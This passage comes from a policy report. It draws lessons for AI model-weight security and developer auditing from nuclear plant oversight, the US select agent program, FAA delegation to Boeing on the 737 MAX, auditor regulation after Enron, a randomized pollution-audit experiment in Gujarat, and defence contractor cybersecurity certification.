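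The NRC missed another chance in 2001. Operators of other plants had found cracked nozzles, and the NRC wanted the plants most at risk to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy asked to wait until its refueling shutdown in spring 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down but accepted a compromise date in mid-February. The agency's inspector general later concluded that the NRC had made this decision largely to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown. FirstEnergy had also given the NRC false information about its earlier inspections.

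The plant stayed closed for two years. In 2005 the NRC proposed a $5.45 million fine, its largest ever, and the following year FirstEnergy agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution for its false statements. The NRC ordered regular inspections of the lids on all reactors of this type. It also trained its inspectors to recognise boric acid corrosion and had them follow up on long-unresolved problems at plants. Later it also began reviewing the plant's safety culture, meaning how staff and managers treat safety concerns.

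Davis-Besse was a safety failure, but a security regime could fail in the same way. The NRC had inspectors on site and the power to close the plant, yet it relied on the company's account and hesitated to impose a costly shutdown. An AI regulator would face the same pressure if it had to take a profitable model offline because of a suspected weakness.

### Did licensing make nuclear power slow and expensive?

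In May 2025, Joe Dominguez, chief executive of Constellation, which operates the most nuclear plants in the United States, called regulatory delay the industry's biggest problem. He complained that companies were answering "silly questions", according to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*.

Applying for a licence is expensive. The NRC charges applicants for its staff's time, at a little over $300 an hour in recent years, and recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates. Preparing the application costs far more. NuScale, which designs small reactors, says it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work on the application for its first design. Some of that money paid for engineering that NuScale would have needed anyway. The NRC then took about three and a half years to review the application.

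Licensing explains only part of the delay. The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied in 2008 for a licence to build two more reactors and received it in 2012, but the reactors didn't enter service until 2023 and 2024. Building them took almost three times as long as getting permission, although nuclear rules can also slow construction. The American Action Forum, a think tank, counts only two plants approved under the earlier framework since 1989, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (2026). That count makes the NRC look more obstructive than it was, because the agency also licensed projects that their owners never built, such as Fermi 3 in Michigan. Money was often the obstacle. NBC Los Angeles reports that about a dozen existing reactors closed in recent years as the industry struggled to compete with cheap natural gas.

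Defenders of the regime argue that independent review protects people and makes nuclear power acceptable to them. No attack has ever caused a release of radiation from an American nuclear power plant, but serious attacks are so rare that this is weak evidence of how much the guards contribute. The mock attacks are better evidence, because they found weaknesses that the plants could then fix.

### The reforms since 2024

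In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which lowered fees for developers of new reactor types and told the NRC to make its oversight more efficient. In May 2025 President Trump went further with Executive Order 14300, which requires the NRC to decide on reactor licences within 18 months and rewrite all its regulations. By November 2026 the NRC had issued final rules that set deadlines for contested hearings, created a licensing route for new reactor types, and let applicants reuse test data from military and Energy Department reactors. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that critics of the data-reuse rule feared it would bypass independent civilian oversight. The NRC replied that it would still review every application itself.

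The NRC is also cutting the hours inspectors spend on its main reactor inspection programme by 38 percent, according to its report to Congress. It will check cybersecurity every three years instead of every two, and nuclear material accounts only "as needed" instead of every three years. Security findings had already fallen by 48 percent in 2025. The NRC attributes this partly to fewer problems in areas such as cybersecurity and partly to a change in how it inspects, so the drop doesn't show that plants became that much more secure.

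The security rules proposed in June 2026 would remove the requirement for at least ten armed responders at each plant. With the NRC's approval, a plant could rely entirely on police or other outside forces. Guards would take part in a full mock attack once every three years instead of every year. The NRC estimates that the whole proposal, which also covers drug testing and spent fuel storage, would save $45 million to $52 million a year. That is about half a million dollars for each of the country's 95 operating reactors.

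Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objects that police may arrive late and lack the training to fight modern terrorists. In the group's *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), he says the proposed changes are simply meant to save reactor owners money. But the group welcomes stricter protection for certain fuels that terrorists could use in a weapon.

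The NRC argues that plants should be free to choose their own methods if they can still defeat the design basis threat. That is reasonable if the NRC tests the results thoroughly. With fewer fixed requirements to check, inspectors have to rely more on exercises to learn whether a defence works, but the NRC plans to stop running those exercises itself. It is also losing staff. FedScoop reports that Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the people leaving were the most experienced and that "interns and fellows" would replace them.

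Even the faster process would be slow for AI. Open-weight models follow the frontier so closely that someone else could publish an equally capable model before an 18-month review ended. Mark and Scher likewise warn that administrative procedures may be too slow. A regulator could reduce the delay by licensing the developer and its data centres in advance, as the NRC approves a plant's defences before it operates. It could then check only what is new about each model.

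## The United States programme for dangerous pathogens

In the United States, the Federal Select Agent Program controls who may possess certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, called "select agents", such as anthrax bacteria, Ebola virus and ricin. Pathogens are a closer parallel to model weights than uranium is. A factory can weigh its uranium to check whether any is missing, but a thief can take a few bacteria from a laboratory and grow more, and every vial in the laboratory's records may still be there.

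*High-Containment Laboratories* (2017), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, traces the rules to security incidents. In 1996, after a man obtained plague bacteria by mail order, Congress ordered controls on transfers. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, it extended the controls to possession and use. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs the programme for agents that threaten people, and APHIS, a branch of the Agriculture Department, runs it for those that threaten animals and plants.

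### What a laboratory has to do

A laboratory may not hold a select agent without what the law calls a registration, so this registration is a licence in the terms used here. Anyone who knowingly holds a select agent without the registration faces up to five years in prison.

The laboratory's application lists the agents, the rooms, the planned work and everyone who will have access. It also names a responsible official, who must make sure the laboratory follows the rules. The laboratory must also write security and safety plans. Inspectors visit before the programme issues a certificate, which lasts up to three years. Approval can take years. One of the seven new laboratories approved in 2024 had applied in 2019, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's annual report. Laboratories also need approval for changes such as adding an agent or a room.

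The FBI checks government records on each person who will have access to the pathogens. The law bars, among others, people convicted of serious crimes, people in the country illegally and unlawful drug users. An approval lasts three years and can cover work at several laboratories.

Stricter rules apply to the agents that pose the greatest risk of deliberate misuse. These "Tier 1" agents include anthrax bacteria and the smallpox and Ebola viruses. The laboratory must assess for itself whether each person is suitable, both before and after granting access, and give staff a way to report concerns about themselves or colleagues. It also needs at least three physical barriers and an alarm system. Guards or police must be able to arrive within 15 minutes, unless the barriers can hold an intruder until they do.

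Laboratories keep inventories of the agents they store and need approval for each transfer. They can only transfer agents to registered laboratories. Inspectors may arrive unannounced. Laboratories must immediately report any theft, loss or release. Releases include needle injuries and other accidents that expose workers. If a laboratory breaks the rules, the programme can agree a correction plan with it, suspend or revoke its registration, or refer it to other agencies for fines or a criminal investigation.

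### The figures for 2024

The newest annual report listed on CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports* in July 2026 covers 2024.

| Measure | 2024 |
|---|---|
| Registered organisations | 230, including 119 with Tier 1 agents |
| People approved for access at year's end | 8,902 |
| People barred after the FBI's check | 18 |
| Inspections | 196 |
| Approved transfers | 231 |
| Reported thefts | 0 |
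| Reported losses | 9 |
| Reported releases | 273 |
| Suspended or revoked registrations | 0 |
| Referrals for possible fines | 1 |

The safety record is better than these numbers make it look. Unregistered laboratories, which may not know that a patient's sample contains a select agent until they have tested it, reported 190 of the 273 releases. Medical checks or treatment were given to 945 people, and none fell ill. One of the nine losses was later found, and the programme attributes the other eight to poor record keeping.

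The Federal Select Agent Program takes the small number of compliance problems as evidence that most laboratories follow the rules. It may be right, but lenient inspectors would also report few problems. The absence of thefts is even weaker evidence, because experts told GAO that someone could secretly remove a sample from a vial and grow it without the inventory showing anything missing.

### The anthrax letters and the vetting of people

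In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI traced the spores to a flask at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland. It concluded that Bruce Ivins, the microbiologist in charge of the flask, had acted alone in sending the letters.

Ivins killed himself in 2008 while prosecutors were preparing charges, so no court tested the evidence. In 2011 a National Research Council committee found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the spores having come from the flask, but that science alone couldn't establish their origin. Some of Ivins's colleagues doubted that he was guilty. The FBI replied that its case rested on the whole investigation, not just the science.

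If the FBI was right that Ivins carried out the attack, checking the organisation wouldn't have stopped it. Fort Detrick had guards and locked rooms, but Ivins was authorised to enter. An inspector can approve a laboratory's security plans and locks while learning little about what any one researcher intends to do.

Vetting people lets the authority exclude one person without closing the laboratory. It also uses government records that an employer may not be able to search, and it creates a list of everyone with access, which investigators can use after a loss. But the check only finds problems that appear in those records. Of the 18 people excluded in 2024, seven were in the country illegally and six had criminal convictions. Ivins would probably have passed the check. A panel of behavioural experts later concluded that his psychiatric history should have disqualified him, but the Army hadn't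 looked into it.

The Tier 1 suitability rules, which took effect after the Ivins case, address this weakness by requiring laboratories to look beyond official records. But they depend on colleagues being willing to report one another, and researchers who fear losing access may avoid seeking treatment.

Government vetting of AI developers' staff would be a small job by comparison. RAND's SL3 would allow at most 170 people per company to work with the weights or run their own code on them, even if its three access groups didn't overlap. Ten developers would therefore need about 1,700 checks every few years, while the pathogen programme granted 4,210 approvals in 2024. Deciding what to look for would be harder, because a foreign intelligence service that wanted to place someone inside an AI company would choose a person with a clean record. The check would therefore need to cover foreign ties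 and pressures such as debt, and the company would have to keep watching for changes.

### Live anthrax from Dugway

In May 2015 a private company in Maryland found live anthrax bacteria in a sample that should have contained only dead ones. The sample came from Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah that supplied killed spores for research and for testing detection equipment. Dugway had sent live bacteria to nearly 200 laboratories over 12 years. According to GAO, nobody became infected.

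Dugway's staff irradiated the spores to kill them, then tried to grow a sample from each batch to check that none had survived. A Pentagon review blamed radiation that didn't reliably kill every spore and tests that used too little material to detect survivors.

The programme's transfer controls didn't help because dead bacteria aren't select agents. Once Dugway had declared a batch dead, it could ship the batch to unregistered laboratories without approval. The controls therefore depended on Dugway's test of its own product. An AI law would have the same weakness if it exempted any model that its developer had evaluated and found harmless.

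The programme had counted ten cases between 2003 and 2015 in which laboratories had not completely killed a pathogen, but GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) found that the true total was unknown, partly because the reporting forms had no question about such cases. New rules in 2017 required laboratories to validate their methods for killing pathogens.

### Agencies that inspected their own laboratories

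GAO's 2017 review criticised the programme for its lack of independence. The CDC and APHIS both have laboratories that work with select agents, so each was partly regulating itself. They had agreed to lead inspections of each other's laboratories, but APHIS led at least three inspections that the CDC should have led, including one of a laboratory that APHIS owned. APHIS officials said they had overlooked a change to the agreement. CDC inspectors also helped inspect CDC laboratories because of their expertise in human diseases.

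Officials defended the arrangement because it gave inspectors access to the agencies' scientists, money and administrative support, and helped the programme respond quickly to the Dugway discovery. The CDC had also moved its inspectors in 2003 to an office with no registered laboratories. Britain instead put pathogen laboratories under an independent health and safety agency.

GAO also doubted that inspectors were checking the right things. Experts and laboratory staff complained that inspectors spent too long counting vials and checking that a nickname such as "Rob" matched a registered "Robert", which left less time to examine dangerous procedures. APHIS officials answered that Congress had created the programme for security, and that it is much easier to check for a lock than to judge whether people work safely.

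Even the checks on physical security had gaps. In 2008 GAO reported that the CDC had approved two laboratories at the highest containment level despite weak perimeter security. Three others had nearly all the controls GAO looked for, but only because the agencies that owned or controlled them had imposed extra requirements. The specific standards for Tier 1 agents followed in 2012.

The programme was also short of staff. Some inspectors spent more than half their time travelling, and APHIS had a security specialist inspecting ventilation systems. One laboratory lost a grant because it waited more than a year for approval of a change. The two agencies' combined budget for the programme in fiscal year 2016 was about $26.5 million, or just under $100,000 for each registered laboratory.

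Both agencies accepted GAO's 11 recommendations, and GAO now lists all of them as implemented. Before and after each inspection, the agencies check that neither leads inspections of its own laboratories. They also commissioned an outside review of the programme's independence and began scheduling inspections based on each laboratory's holdings and past violations. A smaller share of inspection reports is now late. The CDC missed its 30-working-day target for 27 percent of reports in 2016, and the Federal Select Agent Program missed it for 12 percent in 2025. However, the two agencies still run the programme while operating laboratories that it regulates.

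An AI regulator could face the same conflict. If the government owned the most secure data centres, as Nevo proposes, a regulator in the same department would be inspecting its own colleagues.

### The problem with a fixed list

Laboratories can see from a list which agents they need permission to hold. The CDC decides what to list by considering factors such as how contagious an agent is, whether treatments exist, and how easily someone could produce or genetically alter it, according to the Federal Register. The CDC and the Agriculture Department must each review their lists every two years. Reviews can also shorten the lists. For example, the Agriculture Department's December 2024 revision only removed pathogens (Federal Register, 2024).

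Biologists can make new agents faster than that, so a list of only known pathogens will miss the newest ones. In 2018 a team at the University of Alberta described building horsepox, a relative of smallpox that wasn't on the American list, from DNA fragments ordered from a company.

The programme partly deals with this by regulating certain alterations. The 2024 list leaves out the virus that causes COVID-19 but includes versions modified to carry genes that make the original SARS virus more harmful. Laboratories also need approval before certain experiments, such as making a select agent resistant to a drug that doctors rely on. These rules still cover only dangers that regulators have thought of. Outside the programme, no general federal law on laboratory safety and security carries enforceable penalties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety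 and Biosecurity* (2024).

In July 2026 the White House took another approach in its rules for federally funded research, which cover work on any biological agent that could produce certain dangerous results, such as making the agent spread more easily or resist treatment, if the consequences for society could be serious. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) explains that institutions must now check all their life sciences research against these criteria and can lose federal funding for up to five years for violations. The policy doesn't replace the select agent list, which still determines who must register.

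Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the broader test because no number of lists could cover everything research might produce. But even some scientists who want tighter rules fear that the policy's vague wording will make it harder to know which studies the government will fund, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

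Lawmakers face a similar choice with AI. A threshold for computing power, like California's or the lower one in the European Union's AI Act, is as clear as a list and also covers models that nobody has built yet. But it measures the computing power used to train a model rather than what the model can do. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same capability with less computing power, so a dangerous model can fall below the threshold. Regulators would have to keep lowering it, which would bring in more harmless models too.

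Like the 2026 research policy, a capability threshold addresses the danger directly. It would cover a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, however little the model cost to train. But developers can't be sure before training whether a model will cross the threshold, so security duties that apply only after a test could start too late. The result also depends on how good the tests are, as it did at Dugway.

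Further training can also give a model new skills after it has been tested. The pathogen programme handles the equivalent problem by requiring laboratories to get approval before they alter a pathogen in certain ways. A regulator could impose a similar rule on the few companies that hold a closed model's weights, but it would have little hope of enforcing one on everyone who has downloaded an open-weight model.

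## Aircraft certification and company accounts: who checks and who pays

In American aviation, the aircraft maker's own employees do most of the checks that the law requires before a new design can carry passengers. In accounting, companies pay their own auditors. Both systems create a conflict of interest, and so does the usual practice in AI, where developers hire the outsiders who assess them. Aviation and accounting each tightened their rules after a disaster. An experiment on factory pollution in India measured what changed when factories no longer chose or paid their auditors.

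### How the FAA approves an aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate once the manufacturer shows that the design meets the agency's safety standards. The manufacturer also needs approval for its factory, and each finished aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate before delivery. A manufacturer that alters an existing design can apply for an amended type certificate, and the FAA then reviews mainly the changes. Boeing did this for the 737 MAX, the 12th variant of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967.

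The FAA has delegated some of this checking for more than 50 years. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how the arrangement changed. The FAA used to appoint individual engineers at the manufacturers, each with a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, under which it authorises companies instead. Experienced companies then pick the employees who act for the FAA. Boeing had about 1,500 of these designees, who raised problems through Boeing's managers more often than directly with the FAA. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that designees used to know they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would, and he thought this check had gone.

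The FAA intended the programme for well-understood, low-risk work, so that its own staff could concentrate on new and safety-critical designs. But in 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

### What the FAA didn't know about the 737 MAX

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them differently, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle at which the aircraft met the air.

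In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before approval, Boeing was responsible for 79 of 91 tasks. The FAA at first reserved the safety documents covering MCAS for its own staff, but later delegated these to Boeing too.

According to the House committee, Boeing employees worried in 2013 that calling MCAS a new function could lead to more certification work and more pilot training. They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and a designee agreed. Boeing later told the committee that its team had chosen to keep the name MCAS, but the committee replied that the same record showed the name was for internal use only.

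In a Boeing simulator test, one of the company's pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Several designees knew about the test, but none told the FAA, because no rule required it. In 2016 another designee asked what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing concluded that repeated activation broke no requirement and made small adjustments, and the FAA never heard about the concern.

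On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor caused MCAS to push down the nose of a Lion Air flight from Jakarta more than 20 times. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after a similar sensor fault, killing 157. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

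Democratic staff wrote the House report, but the inspector general of the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, confirmed its central point in 2021 that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The inspector general also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, so stricter enforcement of the existing rules wouldn't have been enough.

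The designees were under pressure as well. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents had perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29 percent feared the consequences of reporting it. Two former heads of the MAX programme told the committee they didn't consider this a significant problem. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 employees, only six of whom were senior engineers, or one employee for every 33 designees.

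But more government inspectors wouldn't necessarily have been independent of Boeing either. According to the House committee, FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists over the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection.

### The 2020 law and the door plug

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about systems that, like MCAS, can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew. The FAA must approve a company's choice of designees. Designees may contact the agency directly, and managers who interfere with their work face fines. The FAA can't delegate decisions about critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

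The act required an expert panel to review delegation. In February 2024 the panel reported that Boeing had reduced, but not eliminated, managers' opportunities to retaliate against designees. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing (*Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations*, 2024).

A month before the panel reported, a "door plug", which fills an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug for a repair and closed it again without the four bolts that should have held it in place. This time the FAA had not delegated the final check, because it had taken back the right to issue the MAX's airworthiness certificates in 2019. Its own inspectors had passed the aircraft, but they couldn't see the missing bolts behind a finished cabin wall, and Boeing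 had no record of the work.

The FAA limited production to 38 MAX aircraft a month and, according to American Machinist, sought about $3.1 million in fines for violations in the months around the failure. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed a designee to approve an aircraft the designee considered non-compliant, so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule. The alleged incident came three years after federal law began to address the "undue pressure" reported in the survey.

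Since July 20, 2026, Boeing has again issued the airworthiness certificates for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. Before that, Boeing and FAA inspectors issued them in alternate weeks, and the FAA (2026) found comparable production quality over eight months. This is a sensible way to test a delegate, although Boeing knew it was being tested and the announcement gives no figures. The comparison covers only the approval of individual aircraft, so it doesn't test whether designees would report a flaw in a new design, which is where delegation failed on the MAX.

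The FAA now does more of the design review itself. When it certified the smaller MAX-7 in August 2026, the FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls and other new or safety-critical areas. The approval took almost a decade, partly because Boeing had to redesign the engines' anti-ice system. Two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations from 2021 are still open. One is for the FAA to update its rule on changed designs to deal with new technology in old models.

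### Enron and its auditor

Public companies have to publish accounts that an outside auditor has examined. Enron, an American energy company, hid debts and losses in partnerships that it kept off its books. It went bankrupt in December 2001, weeks after admitting it had overstated its profits by almost $600 million. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had approved the accounts every year. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, so Andersen risked losing both fees if it challenged Enron's managers.

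Nobody independent was checking Andersen. Accounting firms reviewed one another, and Deloitte published a favourable review of Andersen's quality controls a month after Enron's bankruptcy. Andersen employees had destroyed Enron documents, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the jury instructions were faulty, but by then the firm had lost its clients and almost ceased to exist.

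The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 reduced the conflict of interest but did not remove it, because the company still pays its auditor. Auditors may no longer do a client's bookkeeping, design its financial computer systems, value its assets or run its internal audits. They may still sell it tax advice if its audit committee approves. That committee, made up of directors who are independent of the company's managers, now hires the auditor and sets the fee. The partner in charge of an audit has to hand it over after five years, though the firm can stay.

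Congress also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to check the auditors. It registers accounting firms, writes auditing standards, inspects audits and can punish firms or bar them from the work. Public companies and brokers fund it through a compulsory fee, so audit firms can't threaten to withdraw funding. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, appoints the board and approves its budget.

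### What the PCAOB finds

The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. It mostly picks audits it considers risky, plus some at random. The most serious finding is that the auditor signed off without enough evidence. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports the share of examined audits that received this finding in the 2025 inspections:

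| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| These "Big Four" combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

The results are worse outside the largest firms' audits of public companies. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that 66 percent of the brokerage audits inspected in 2025 had faults.

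The deficiency rates show that auditors often sign off on accounts with too little evidence, even when they know an inspector may look at their files. The rates don't apply to all of a firm's work, because inspectors look for risky audits. A deficient audit also doesn't necessarily mean that the accounts are wrong, as the PCAOB (2026) notes in its report on Deloitte.

The sudden improvement in 2025 is hard to interpret. EY attributes its result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the probability of a fall as large as the Big Four's occurring by chance at 1 in 14,000, and suggests that the regulator may have become more lenient. Firms can contest a draft report before the PCAOB publishes it, and the four reports are dated up to nine weeks apart, which might mean that some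 firms got findings removed. The post acknowledges that this is speculation, and the evidence is confidential by law. A change in how inspectors chose audits could also have lowered the rate. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* gives a Big Four rate of 12 percent for 2020, so the rate has been low before.

Outsiders have reason to suspect leniency because the PCAOB's position has weakened. In 2025 the House voted to abolish it, but the Senate dropped the idea. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board members, and the new chairman spent forty years at EY (SEC, 2026). The PCAOB's budget fell by 9.4 percent to $362.1 million in 2026, and *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026) reports a further cut. Enforcement had already slowed in 2025. *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB)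 Enforcement Activity* (Cornerstone Research, 2026) counts 28 completed cases against auditors that year before the previous chair left in July, and five afterward.

The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, says that oversight of the PCAOB prevents "potentially excessive burdens" and that the cuts don't diminish its mission. He may be right that the PCAOB can do the same work for less money. Even so, the PCAOB shows that a compulsory fee protects a regulator from the firms it inspects but not from whoever appoints its board and approves its budget.

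### The experiment in Gujarat

Accounting reforms came in all at once and applied to everyone, so their separate effects are hard to measure. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan got better evidence from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat required certain factories to have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year and report to its pollution regulator. The factories chose and paid the auditors.

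The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year trial at 473 factories. About half kept the old system. For the rest, chosen at random, the rules changed in several ways:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
- Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements soon after the auditor's visit, without the auditor knowing in advance which ones.
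- In the second year, auditors whose readings had been more accurate earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust). Independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules in the same year were more truthful under the new ones, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from using more honest people.

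Emissions from the factories under the new rules also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. That is modest compared with the differences between factories, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. They presumably cleaned up because the regulator could now see and punish serious violations.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment would achieve without the central pool or the repeat measurements. The setting also suited re-checking, because two competent engineers who measure the same chimney in the same month should get similar numbers. The Gujarat reforms would therefore transfer best to the parts of an AI audit that don't depend on the auditor's judgement.

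### Who selects, pays, re-checks and disqualifies

| System | Who selects the checker | Who pays | Who re-checks | Who can disqualify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing's designees during the MAX's approval | Boeing | Boeing | The FAA, for some tasks | Boeing or the FAA |
| Company accounts before 2002 | The company, often its managers | The company | Other accounting firms | The SEC and state licensing boards |
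| Company accounts since 2002 | Independent directors | The company | The PCAOB | The PCAOB, the SEC and state boards |
| Gujarat's old system | The factory | The factory | Hardly anyone | The pollution regulator |
| Gujarat's trial | Chance | A central pool | Independent engineers | The pollution regulator |

An AI regulator could copy the Gujarat trial by charging developers a fee and assigning auditors to them at random. A developer then couldn't reward a lenient auditor with next year's contract. But random assignment needs a pool of competent auditors with no ties to the developer, and frontier AI doesn't yet have many. Until it does, the regulator could choose each auditor itself and limit how long they stay with the same developer. It would also have to forbid auditors from selling the developer other services, because the developer could otherwise reward leniency with consulting work.

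Re-checks have to be unpredictable. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, through former PCAOB employees it had hired and one who still worked there. KPMG staff then reviewed some of those audits again before the inspectors arrived. The SEC fined the firm $50 million in 2019. AI regulators would have to guard their inspection plans closely, because the same few experts move between developers, auditors and government.

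The threat of disqualification is weakest when there are few auditors. The Big Four accounting firms audit companies that make up about 80 percent of the American stock market's value, so barring one firm would leave thousands of companies looking for another auditor at once. American states have begun to write audits into their AI laws, and a regulator with only two or three qualified AI auditors would be just as reluctant to bar one. It could more credibly threaten to bar individuals, as the PCAOB does, or to make a firm repeat a bad audit at its own expense.

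### Does a lack of expertise justify delegation?

Regulators delegate mainly because the industry has more experts and knows its products better. Aero Corner's *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX and 787* notes that the FAA has never had enough inspectors to clear every new aircraft itself. Other countries' aviation authorities delegate too. The safety record also supports the practice, since one passenger died on American airlines from 2010 to 2018, when manufacturers did most of the certification work.

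But that record comes mostly from mature designs, with standards that engineers had refined over decades. The MAX crashes involved a new function in an old aircraft, the kind of work that the FAA had meant to keep for itself. Boeing's designees had the expertise, and some of them spotted the right problems, but the FAA didn't hear about them. An agency that delegates because it lacks experts still needs enough of them to recognise which questions are too important to delegate, and it needs to hear directly from the people doing the checks.

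Delegation can also make the shortage of expertise worse. An international review that the FAA commissioned after the crashes warned that the agency's engineers might have lacked the insight to assess the MAX because they had been so little involved in certifying it. A government that left all AI testing to developers could likewise end up with staff who can't tell what is missing from a developer's report.

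The shortage is more severe in AI than in aviation, but so is the problem with delegating. Few features of a frontier model are "well-understood" in the FAA's sense, and developers disagree about how to test for dangerous capabilities. A regulator could reasonably let a developer's employees certify routine matters, such as whether the company installed security updates on time, and re-check a sample. It would need its own specialists, or auditors it had chosen, to judge whether a new model is dangerous and whether the developer's security would stop a capable thief. The developer's employees would still know the most about both questions, so the law could require them to report serious doubts directly to the regulator, even when no one has broken a specific rule. Such a requirement would have covered the 10-second test at Boeing.

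## Cybersecurity certification of American defence contractors

American defence contractors keep weapon drawings, test results and other sensitive but unclassified information on their own networks. For years the Pentagon let them vouch for their own security. It then set up a system of outside assessors, but in July 2026 it suspended the requirement to use them, four months before the main phase was due to begin. The system is the closest precedent among established regimes for auditing how well a company protects digital files.

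### When contractors vouched for themselves

The government calls this material controlled unclassified information (CUI). Since October 2016, a standard clause in Pentagon contracts has required companies that hold CUI to follow NIST SP 800-171, a list of 110 security requirements from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. They cover 14 areas, such as who may log in, how staff handle portable drives and how quickly the company fixes known software flaws. Contractors must also report cyber incidents within 72 hours and impose the same duties on their subcontractors, according to NCMBC's *CMMC Updates* (2026), a guide from a North Carolina business centre.

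A company bidding for a contract had to attest that it met the requirements or would meet them. It could satisfy some requirements with a plan to meet them later, so a missing safeguard didn't necessarily make its statement false. But the Pentagon's contracting offices had no process for checking the safeguards or the plans before awarding a contract.

### What government auditors found

In 2018 the Secretary of Defense asked the DoD Office of Inspector General to look into contractors' security, which led to the *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019). The auditors picked 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million. Seventeen were unsuitable, for example because they held no controlled unclassified information, so the auditors assessed the other nine and revisited one from an earlier audit.

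At one of the ten contractors, the auditors examined only a leak of classified information, which had stayed on a commercial cloud service for almost two years. They found weaknesses at the other nine. Seven companies didn't enforce multifactor authentication, which requires something like a security token as well as a password. Six were slow to fix known flaws, and six didn't protect controlled unclassified information (CUI) on portable drives. One company's system administrator said that multifactor authentication was a financial hardship for small businesses. The Pentagon also didn't know which of its contractors held CUI.

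Later checks gave similar results. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that a 2022 audit found that four of ten academic and research contractors didn't enforce multifactor authentication or strong passwords. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) covers five audits of 29 contractors in all, including two contractors examined in an audit of the Pentagon's AI data and technology. By October 2023, 24 of the auditors' 116 recommendations were still open, some after four years.

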